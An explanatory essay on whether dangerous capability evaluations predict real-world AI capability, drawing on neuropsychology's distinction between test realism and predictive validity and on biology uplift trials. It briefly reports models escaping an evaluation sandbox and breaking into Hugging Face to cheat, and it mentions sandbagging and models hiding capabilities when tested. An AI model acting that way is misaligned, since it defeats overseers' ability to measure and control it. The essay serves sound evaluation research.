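# Do dangerous capability evaluations predict what AI models can do in the world?

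## What dangerous capability evaluations are meant to tell us

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations typically cover making a pathogen, breaking into computer networks, manipulating people and speeding up the development of more capable AI. Companies that build the most advanced models run them before releasing a new model, and sometimes during its training, to help decide what safeguards it needs. Any harm would occur outside the controlled conditions of the test, so an evaluation's value depends on how well its results predict what happens outside those conditions.

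Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). By "extreme" they meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the political order. They listed nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and "self-proliferation" (a model's ability to escape its developer's computers and keep itself running). They expected the developer's staff to do much of the testing, because they know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers and independent auditors would add their own tests. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute now test models too.

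### Kinds of evaluation

Question sets are the simplest kind of evaluation. The model answers a fixed list of questions, often multiple choice, and its score is the share it gets right. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways these scores can mislead. A model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, or it may have seen the questions during training. Once most models score near the top, the set can no longer distinguish between them.

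In other tests, the model acts as an AI agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through many steps towards a goal. The tester might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw, then check whether it succeeded. A simulated environment combines many such tasks in one setting, such as a copy of a company's network with dozens of machines. The model must then also work out what to do next, which isn't necessary when the tasks are given separately. The simulation can still leave out parts of the real setting, such as a security team that fights back.

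Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. Uplift trials measure this by randomly assigning participants to work with or without the model. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute the difference in results in a well-run trial to model access. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the effect of giving people access differs from the effect on those who actually use the model, and neither result automatically applies to other participants, tasks or versions of the model.

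Developers usually add red-teaming, in which experts probe the model freely for weaknesses. Red teams can adapt their methods to the model, but their findings depend heavily on who is on the team and how long they have.

### How a result becomes a decision

Developers use evaluation results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and attribute laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks.

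The best-documented case of a company applying a threshold is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required stricter safeguards, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, if the model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below.

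Anthropic tested this with proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work, because it could not let volunteers build a weapon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some proxy tasks but stayed far enough below the threshold to keep the older safeguards. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

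Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, though it never concluded that the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. It went on testing and kept open the option of removing the safeguards later. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Under the safeguards, separate AI models screened users' messages and Claude's replies to block a narrow range of weapons-related material, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers also released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

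A policy like this depends on rule-out claims, which are claims, based on test results, that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. These claims have become harder to make. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps the ASL-3 protections but does not specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's admission that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

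### Why failure proves less than success

When a model completes a task, it shows that it can do at least that much under the conditions of the test, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Someone still has to check that the model didn't cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score earned that way is poor evidence of how well the models can do the tasks on the test, although the break-in itself is strong evidence that they can hack.

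A model's failure on a task is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success, partly for statistical reasons. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would fail 30 times in a row about once in twenty, so 30 straight failures cannot rule out a rate that high by the usual 95% standard. Such a rate could matter because an attacker may need only one success.

The bigger difficulty is that the attacker will not work under the tester's conditions. A model's results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training used to bring out its best performance. In one case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, better tooling raised the share of a set of software flaws that GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 71%. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

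Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capability. That seems right for the model's full potential. But a decision about misuse needs only evidence that the people one is worried about would also fail to get the dangerous result, as Barnett and Thiergart partly concede. To provide that evidence, testers have to know the routes an attacker might take and get more out of the model than the attacker would, perhaps by using a version without safety training. They also have to keep the weights from leaking, since a thief could work on elicitation for as long as he liked.

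Failure on a task is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the task is an easy and unavoidable part of the harmful project, because a model that cannot do the easy part should not manage the whole. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this inference too. They argue that a model may pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, and that milder "precursor" abilities need not appear before the dangerous ones. Ruling out a capability therefore requires separate support for each of several assumptions about attackers, elicitation and the choice of tasks, whereas one verified transcript may be enough to show that a model has the capability.

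### What the test is supposed to predict

A criterion is the real-world outcome that a test should predict, and researchers can check the test against it. People discussing dangerous capabilities often switch between three criteria without saying so.

Dangerous capability evaluations are meant to tell us, among other things, what a model can do in the field, meaning any setting outside the test, with live systems, physical materials, real users or real opponents. This could include, for example, breaking into a company's network while its security staff are watching.

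Another question is what a person can do with the model's help, and the answer depends on the person. CSIS describes a novice, a trained expert and a state laboratory as starting from different levels of capability, so the same model can make the decisive difference for one and leave another far short. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people and the model performed together. Anthropic's weapons threshold is about assisted people, so a model's score on questions it answers alone is only indirect evidence of whether it meets that threshold.

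The last is whether harm occurs, which requires someone who wants to cause it, the necessary materials, and defences that fail. We would expect a year without an AI-assisted biological attack if models were incapable, and also if they were capable but well guarded, or if nobody had seriously tried. If an evaluation correctly identifies a danger and the developer responds with safeguards that work, the harm never occurs, and the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

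Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. One model might be able to write working malware but refuse nearly every request for it, while another might comply but write code that doesn't work. Shevlane and colleagues gave propensity its own family of tests, which they called alignment evaluations. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, goes further and scores hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately, in units that can't be meaningfully added together. A model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions in the few it answers. In a capability test, a refusal can look like an inability, so the result may understate what a user could get from the model by finding a way round the refusal.

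### The evaluation gap

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute the gap to three limitations: many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, benchmark scores alone are a poor guide to behaviour in use, and no set of tests can cover every way a system might fail.

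When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

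These findings concern reliability in ordinary use, so applying them to weapons or hacking requires care. For ordinary work, Bengio and colleagues find that controlled tests often overstate how useful a system will be. They also worry that tests could understate dangerous capabilities, because models have become better at telling a test from real use (evaluation awareness) and could hide what they can do. An "evaluation gap" could therefore mean that a model is either less or more dangerous than its score suggests.

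### Resemblance and prediction

The phrase also covers two different complaints, that tests look too little like the real activity and that their scores do not predict real outcomes. Neuropsychologists, who have long had to judge from tests in a clinic how patients will cope at home or at work, distinguish the two. Verisimilitude is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble those of the real activity. Veridicality is how well its scores statistically predict real-world outcomes. Horan, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, stress that people assess verisimilitude by judgement, whereas assessing veridicality requires data on actual outcomes. They warn that more verisimilitude "does not guarantee" more veridicality. In the AI literature, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses "predictive validity"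 for much the same thing as veridicality, and urges evaluators to prioritise it.

An invented case shows how the two can differ. Suppose twenty models have each tried to break into the same hundred company networks, with the owners' permission, and the criterion is the share of networks each model got into. Four imaginary tests might compare with that criterion as follows.

| | Scores track the break-ins | Scores do not track the break-ins |
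|---|---|---|
| **Resembles real hacking** | Models attack thirty varied replicas of office networks while security staff try to stop them. Those that do well also get into more of the real networks. | Models attack one painstaking replica of a bank. An odd login page stops nearly all of them at the start, so the score mostly records which ones hit on a way round it. |
| **Does not resemble it** | Models solve long logic puzzles. The ranking nearly matches the ranking on real networks, because both tasks require keeping many steps straight. | Models answer multiple-choice questions on the history of famous hacks. Almost all score above 95%, and the small differences mean nothing. |

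The replica of the bank would impress a visitor far more than the puzzles would, but it would be less useful to a developer. However, the puzzles are predictive only as long as puzzle-solving and hacking draw on the same underlying ability. A developer who trained a model on puzzles could raise its score without making it able to break into any more networks. Training for a realistic test is at least partly training for the real task, so it is also useful for a test to resemble that task, although resemblance does not prove that the test is predictive.

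### Reading a correlation

The usual measure of veridicality is the correlation coefficient, *r*. To compute it for the twenty models, we express each model's test score and its result on the real networks as the number of standard deviations (a measure of spread) each lies above or below its average across the models. We then multiply each model's two numbers and average the products. *r* lies between −1 and 1. At 1, the points fall exactly on a rising straight line. At −1, they fall exactly on a falling one, so higher scores go with worse results. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict the results from the scores.

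The square of the correlation, *r*, is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line prediction from test scores accounts for. Horan and colleagues put the typical correlation between traditional cognitive tests and everyday functioning in schizophrenia at 0.20 to 0.30, so the scores account for 4 to 9% of the variation in functioning. With an *r* of 0.3, the typical prediction error is about 95% as large as it would be if one ignored the test and guessed the average for everyone. An *r* of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variation and reduces the typical error to about 44% of the error from guessing the average.

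High correlations between AI tests can be misleading. Newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any two measures will rise together across several generations of models, even if they have little to do with each other.

A more serious problem for thresholds is that a correlation doesn't show whether test scores match real success rates. Suppose three models score 2%, 4% and 6% on a test, then break into 20%, 40% and 60% of real networks. The correlation is a perfect 1, but a developer that read the scores as success rates and set its threshold at 10% would have cleared all three models.

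## How neuropsychology separated resemblance from prediction

Neuropsychologists measure memory, attention, planning and other mental abilities, mostly in people with a brain injury or disease. When the field became prominent in the middle of the twentieth century, much of its clinical work was using test scores to infer where a patient's brain was damaged. Doctors now use brain scans for most of that work. According to *Neuropsychology and the Prediction of Everyday Functioning* (Marcotte, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues, 2022), they increasingly refer patients to find out instead whether they will be able to work, handle money, drive or live alone. Courts also need to know, because compensation for an injury may depend on the answer.

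Clinicians often tried to answer these new questions with the old tests. In the Stroop test, for example, a patient sees the word "red" printed in blue ink and has to say "blue", suppressing the urge to read the word. A driver who is halfway across a junction when the light turns red might need the same ability to suppress the urge to brake. That is a reasonable guess, but only data on drivers can confirm it. In 1981, Heaton and Pendleton asked more generally whether tests developed to detect and locate brain damage can predict how a patient will manage in daily life.

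### Sorting cards and running errands

Executive functions are the abilities people use to plan, organise and carry out purposeful action. Two tests of these abilities show how widely the possible answers differ.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test resembles hardly anything in ordinary life. The patient matches cards printed with coloured shapes to a set of key cards. The examiner says only whether each match is right or wrong, so the patient has to work out whether to match by colour, shape or number. Once the patient has done so, the examiner changes the rule without warning and counts how often the patient sticks to the old one.

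Shallice and Burgess introduced the Multiple Errands Test in 1991. It takes place in a real shopping area. The patient gets a list of errands, such as buying a few items, finding out some facts and being at a certain place at a certain time, along with rules about spending little and not entering shops needlessly. An examiner follows the patient and records missed errands and broken rules. Other researchers have since made versions for hospitals and virtual reality.

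The shopping trip clearly has more verisimilitude, and most people would guess that it also better predicts how a patient will cope at home. Whether it does, and so has more veridicality, depends on how patients who did well on it later fared compared with those who did badly. For a long time, the field's vocabulary made it easy to overlook the difference between verisimilitude and veridicality.

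### Brunswik's term and the split of 1996

Psychologists usually discuss both resemblance and prediction under the name "ecological validity". The term had a different meaning when Egon Brunswik, who studied perception, coined it in the 1940s. According to *Conceptualization of the term “ecological validity” in neuropsychological research on executive function* (Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues, 2024), he meant how much a perception reveals about the real properties of the thing perceived. For example, haze usually makes distant hills look paler than near ones, so paleness is a cue to distance. Its ecological validity is high if paleness and distance are closely correlated across the landscapes a person sees. Brunswik's idea was closer to prediction than to resemblance, because it concerned how well one thing indicates another.

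The meaning of "ecological validity" then changed. In the 1960s and 1970s, experimental psychologists used the term for how closely an experiment paralleled cause and effect in the real world. By the 1980s, others were applying it to intelligence tests, asking whether IQ alone could explain how people functioned outside the testing room. Neuropsychologists began using it soon afterwards, and in 1996 Sbordone and Long edited a textbook on the subject. Some later accounts attribute the modern sense to Brunswik. Marcotte and colleagues, for instance, write that he asked whether findings from a controlled setting generalise to the real world.

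The 1996 textbook contained two conflicting definitions of ecological validity. Sbordone defined it as a relationship between test performance and real-world behaviour that allows prediction. In another chapter, Franzen and Wilhelm split the concept into verisimilitude and veridicality and held that validating a test involves investigating both. Researchers interested in veridicality could take an existing test, however artificial, and look for correlations with patients' everyday functioning, while those interested in verisimilitude could design a new test around everyday tasks. A lifelike test requires a smaller inference from score to everyday functioning, but researchers still have to check whether that inference is correct.

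### How well the tests predict

In *The ecological validity of tests of executive function*, Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (1998) ran one of the larger early checks. They gave a range of tests to 92 patients with various neurological conditions and to 216 control participants. Six of the tests yielded ten measures of executive function. Relatives or carers who knew the patients well filled in a questionnaire about their everyday problems with planning, self-control and the like, and the researchers used these reports as the criterion for judging the tests.

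Every test significantly predicted at least some of the problems the carers reported. That is a modest standard, since ten measures and a list of problems give many chances of a match. Burgess and colleagues got a more useful result from factor analysis, a statistical method for seeing which measures go together. They found that the tests related differently to three underlying factors, which they called inhibition, intentionality and executive memory. A patient's score on one test could therefore help predict impulsive behaviour but be nearly useless for judging whether he would carry out his plans.

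Five years later, Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe (2003) reached a similar conclusion in their review, *The ecological validity of neuropsychological tests*. They found that many tests predicted everyday cognitive skills moderately well, and that the link was strongest when the outcome matched the ability tested. A memory test should predict forgotten appointments better than success at work. They also listed factors that might change the result, including the type of patient, the severity of the illness, the time since the injury and who reported the outcome.

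Who rates the patient's everyday functioning matters a great deal. *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia*, a later study of a computerised test, summarises the review's findings on executive tests. In the six studies it covers, test scores did not correlate significantly with patients' self-reports but did correlate with ratings by clinicians or relatives. A researcher who had asked only the patients would have found no significant evidence that the tests predicted everyday functioning. Patients with brain damage may lack insight into their own difficulties, as Marcotte and colleagues point out, and depressed patients may underrate what they can do. Relatives are also biased, and some see the patient only in situations that bring out the patient's best or worst.

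Marcotte and colleagues draw on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. On average, cognition accounted for 21 to 27% of the variation in everyday functioning, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.5. Individual studies ranged from 0 to 80%. The average may overstate how well cognitive tests predict everyday functioning, because some of the studies measured it with further tests, such as filling a pill dispenser in a clinic, and people who do well on one test in a clinic tend to do well on another. Researchers have tested some patients' driving on real roads, but they generally have not found cut-off scores that a clinician could use to decide whether a particular person is fit to drive.

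### What strategies and surroundings add

Part of the missing variation comes from things that testers deliberately exclude by working in a quiet room. Chaytor, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Burr (2006), in *Improving the ecological validity of executive functioning assessment*, tried to measure some of them. They used four traditional tests, including the Stroop and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, to predict scores on two questionnaires about everyday executive ability. Together, the tests accounted for 18 to 20% of the variation in questionnaire scores, which reduces the typical prediction error by only about 10%.

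Chaytor and colleagues then added information about patients' lives outside the clinic, including how they compensated for their difficulties and how mentally demanding their surroundings were. This significantly increased the share of variation the researchers could account for.

Test scores can differ from everyday performance because people may use different strategies and face different demands outside the test. A woman with a poor memory may fail a memory test but never miss a pill at home because she sets an alarm. Another patient may remember the words on a test list by grouping them by meaning, but never think to do this with a shopping list. A mild impairment that goes unnoticed in a routine job may be obvious in a hectic one. Marcotte and colleagues describe a study in which researchers watched for such strategies directly. The strategies helped to predict whether people completed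 an everyday memory task, even after the researchers accounted for general cognition, questionnaires and lifelike tests. In *Real-World Compensatory Strategy Use in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Beech found that the quality of people's strategies also improved the prediction.

What a person can do may differ from what the person does in daily life. Clinicians usually try to draw out a patient's best performance, so they remove noise, keep tasks short and offer encouragement. This can make the patient look more capable than he will be when tired and distracted. Taking away his notes and reminders can make him look less capable than he is with them. A clinic score can therefore err in either direction, and a more lifelike task won't necessarily correct the error if the patient still has no phone and nobody to ask.

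Ziemnik and Suchy gave 50 older adults the Pillbox Test, a laboratory version of organising one's medicines, and counted their pills at home each week to measure how accurately they took them. A task that involved making sequences of movements, and had nothing to do with medicines, was better than the Pillbox Test at identifying who managed their pills accurately, and accounted for more of the variation in accuracy. One study of 50 people cannot establish that movement tasks are better in general, but it contradicts the assumption that the more lifelike test must predict better.

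### What researchers meant by "ecologically valid"

Suchy and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers made that assumption. They collected 90 articles, published between 1998 and 2022, that described a lifelike test of executive functions as ecological in some sense. At least two of them read each article to work out what "ecological" meant in it.

Only 28 of the 90 articles defined ecological validity. Of these definitions, 24 required prediction (14 of them also required resemblance), and the other four required resemblance alone. There was more confusion in the articles that did not define the term. In 26 of them, the authors called a test ecologically valid without connecting the term to their results. Seven of these 26 seemed to rely on appearance alone, and in twelve Suchy and colleagues could not tell what the authors meant. Across all 90 articles, about a third used the term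 to mean prediction and another third used it to mean both prediction and resemblance. The rest relied on resemblance alone or on something else (such as a correlation with other tests), or were unclear.

Researchers who defined ecological validity did not always apply their own definition. In 2009 Chevignard and colleagues published a study of a cooking test for children with brain injuries. They defined an ecologically valid test as one that should predict functioning in the child's natural environment, but when they compared the children's results with two measures of daily functioning, they found no association with either. They still called the test ecologically valid, though their results did not support the label. The study had only ten injured children and 18 controls, so it could easily have missed a real relationship and doesn't show that the test fails to predict daily functioning.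 Suchy and colleagues found two more articles in which researchers claimed ecological validity despite negative results of their own.

Part of the damage is to the reputation of older tests. Some researchers have called traditional tests ecologically valid because they found that the tests predict daily functioning. Others routinely say these tests lack ecological validity, sometimes meaning only that they look artificial. A clinician who reads the second group may conclude that the tests cannot predict daily functioning, and choose a more realistic replacement that nobody has validated. Researchers developed more than 50 new tests of executive functions in pursuit of ecological validity, but according to Suchy and colleagues, only one had reached regular clinical use.

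Where researchers did look for evidence, it was often weak. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), a companion review by Suchy's group, examined 32 articles that claimed to have demonstrated the ecological validity of a new lifelike test. Only 19 based that claim on predicting outcomes. Most of those 19 used rating scales as the outcome measure, had small samples, and did not correct for making many comparisons. The studies of "naturalistic" tests were especially weak.

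Suchy and colleagues propose replacing the term "ecological validity" with "criterion validity", which means a test's association with a specified outside outcome. They have a stake in the debate, since Suchy co-wrote the medication study and has published other results in which lifelike tests did no better than artificial ones. They also reviewed only lifelike tests, which researchers are most likely to leave unvalidated because they look realistic. Still, the change would be useful because anyone who claims criterion validity has to name the criterion.

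### The case for lifelike tests

Resemblance still has some value, and the researchers who have argued hardest for it have good reasons. In *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures*, Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006) note that traditional tests like the Wisconsin cards and the Stroop grew almost by accident out of older experimental programmes, whose theories psychologists have largely abandoned. Nobody chose these tests because they captured what patients find difficult. Burgess and colleagues instead propose "function-led" development, which begins with an activity that people have to manage in life and then builds a test that represents it. Their main example is the Multiple Errands Test.

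This approach can catch problems that artificial tests miss. Some patients perform normally on traditional executive tests but clearly struggle to organise their daily lives. On a shopping trip, they must decide what to do next, when to stop and which rule applies. In a conventional test, the examiner makes most of those decisions, so the test may never reveal that a patient has trouble organising himself without instructions. Burgess and colleagues also value transparency. A clinician who sees a patient forget half his errands has a fair idea of what the result means, whereas a card-sorting score is harder to interpret.

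Some lifelike tests have also predicted everyday functioning. In one of the studies that Suchy and colleagues collected, 30 people with brain injuries took the hospital version of the Multiple Errands Test when they were discharged, and their scores correlated significantly with how they were managing daily life three months later. That correlation is much better evidence for the test than its resemblance to everyday errands. In another of the studies, 120 healthy children took a lifelike set of executive tests, and their results did not match questionnaires about their everyday behaviour.

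In *Ecological validity in neurocognitive assessment*, a review of 83 articles, Pinto, Dores and colleagues (2023) conclude that how well a test generalises depends on how well it represents natural situations. This mixed record does not support so strong a conclusion. They offer a checklist for making tests more representative, but leave for future research whether tests that score higher on it predict better. The medication study is one reason to doubt that they always will.

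A test that closely resembles one specific task can also go out of date or suit too few people. Marcotte and colleagues mention tests that ask patients to write a cheque, although many now pay their bills online. A test that copies a task in one setting may also be a poor guide to how the same person does a similar task elsewhere. So it seems best to use resemblance to find promising tests and to notice what existing ones leave out. How much weight to give a score is a separate question, and answering it requires data on real-world outcomes.

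### How far the analogy with AI goes

In Suchy and colleagues' review, researchers who worked with computerised and virtual-reality tests were the most likely to use "ecologically valid" to mean something other than prediction. Suchy and colleagues suspect that the developers focused so much on imitating the natural environment that they lost sight of what the test was for. People who build dangerous capability evaluations could make the same mistake, because they too are replacing artificial question sets with elaborate simulations, and realism is easier to achieve and admire than a correlation with outcomes.

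Some parts of the comparison work well. Tools help a model roughly as alarms and lists help a patient. The effect can be very large, as with the better tooling for GPT-4 Turbo that Barnett and Thiergart describe. Defences correspond to the patient's environment. A model that gets into a neglected office network may fail against an alert security team, just as a mild impairment that is harmless in an undemanding job can be disabling in a harder one. Evaluators could follow Chaytor and colleagues by measuring both, and report each result with the tools the model had and the defences it faced.

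AI evaluators have an advantage over neuropsychologists because they can start the same model afresh hundreds of times, with and without a given tool, and against weak and strong defences, whereas a patient who has taken the Multiple Errands Test once remembers it. But a model used in an attack faces opponents, which a patient running errands does not. Attackers choose their targets and improve their tools, and defenders respond, so the relationship between a test score and success in the field can change while the model stays the same.

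The supply of subjects is a more serious difference. Burgess and colleagues could test 308 people in 1998, but only a small number of leading AI models exist at any time, and models from the same company have much in common. This limits what a correlation across models can establish. Models also change quickly. The Wisconsin cards date from the 1940s, and findings about them remain useful for decades because human brains stay much the same. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 in about nine months. By the time researchers have gathered real-world outcomes for one model, its developer may have replaced it with another that reaches similar scores by different means.

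Neuropsychologists mostly study common outcomes, such as taking medication or paying bills, and they too have trouble when the outcome is rare. Marcotte and colleagues explain that car crashes are a poor criterion for a test of driving ability because few drivers have them, police may hear only of the severe ones, and they depend on other drivers, road conditions and how far a person drives. The worst outcomes that AI evaluators worry about are much rarer than car crashes and depend even more on what other people do.

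Driving researchers partly avoid the problem by watching patients drive on real roads, which gives them an outcome for every driver without waiting for an accident. The nearest equivalent in hacking is to let a model attack a live network with the owner's permission. Nobody can run the equivalent for a pandemic pathogen. Researchers can check a pathogen test only against the parts of the work that are safe to carry out, and must then infer from success or failure on those parts whether the whole would succeed.

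## Biology: from virology questions to work in a laboratory

Researchers have come closer in biology than in other fields to checking a dangerous capability evaluation against the work it is meant to predict. To find out whether an AI model can help someone make a virus, they have tested models on written questions, tested novices on such questions with a model's help, and had novices work in a laboratory with harmless materials. Models that outscored experts on written questions helped novices much less in the laboratory than most forecasters expected. Researchers disagree about why, and the explanation affects how well the result applies to newer models.

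### Questions for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right about once in 16 attempts, and one with ten statements about once in a thousand. Virologists averaged about 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or an AI model.

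In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) call this kind of testing a helpful proxy, but warn that it could overstate or understate what people can do with a model. It could understate this because a person can question several models for hours and gradually improve a plan, which a single answer doesn't capture. It could overstate it because experts wrote the questions in precise technical terms, while a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or recognise a wrong answer.

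### Novices with a model's help

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy took the written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one longer computing task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

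Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times, which is still a large gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 28% with models and 5% without, so with models they did better than the virologists.

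The models often did even better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%, below the experts' 33%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, models alone scored about 60% and novices using them about 42%. Most participants (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This makes sense because a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one would often do best by copying the model's. A model's own score therefore often overestimated how well these novices would do with its help. One exception was a test of pathogen knowledge, on which the novices did about as well as the models alone.

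Models did not help on only one set, an expert-level exercise in designing a virus experiment, where participants scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage because participants no longer had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret. If they are right about the paper, models may help an attacker less if the attacker already knows what to read.

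Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The study therefore suggests that a novice in 2025 could obtain a good deal of restricted knowledge, though the written tests depended on only ten people. A novice who obtained this knowledge would not necessarily have been able to use it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. Most of the researchers worked for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people, mainly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June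 to August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous material.

The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring genetic material. Participants got safety training, an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

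Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A ratio of 1 would mean that models made no difference.

The group with models mostly had better results on the separate tasks, including the rates reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

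| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

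The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap in their favour at least as large as the one observed about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, a difference that met the standard. This is weaker evidence than the full comparison because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would show a difference by luck. A moderate benefit for cell culture seems likely.

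The researchers also measured how far people got, dividing the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models reached every step except the last one in molecular cloning. A statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further. The lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps within a task aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards the earlier ones, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at several steps.

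Finally, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. They had not planned this analysis and ran it because so few people had completed the tasks. The 1.42 is a reasonable guess at the size of the effect, but there may be no effect.

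### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

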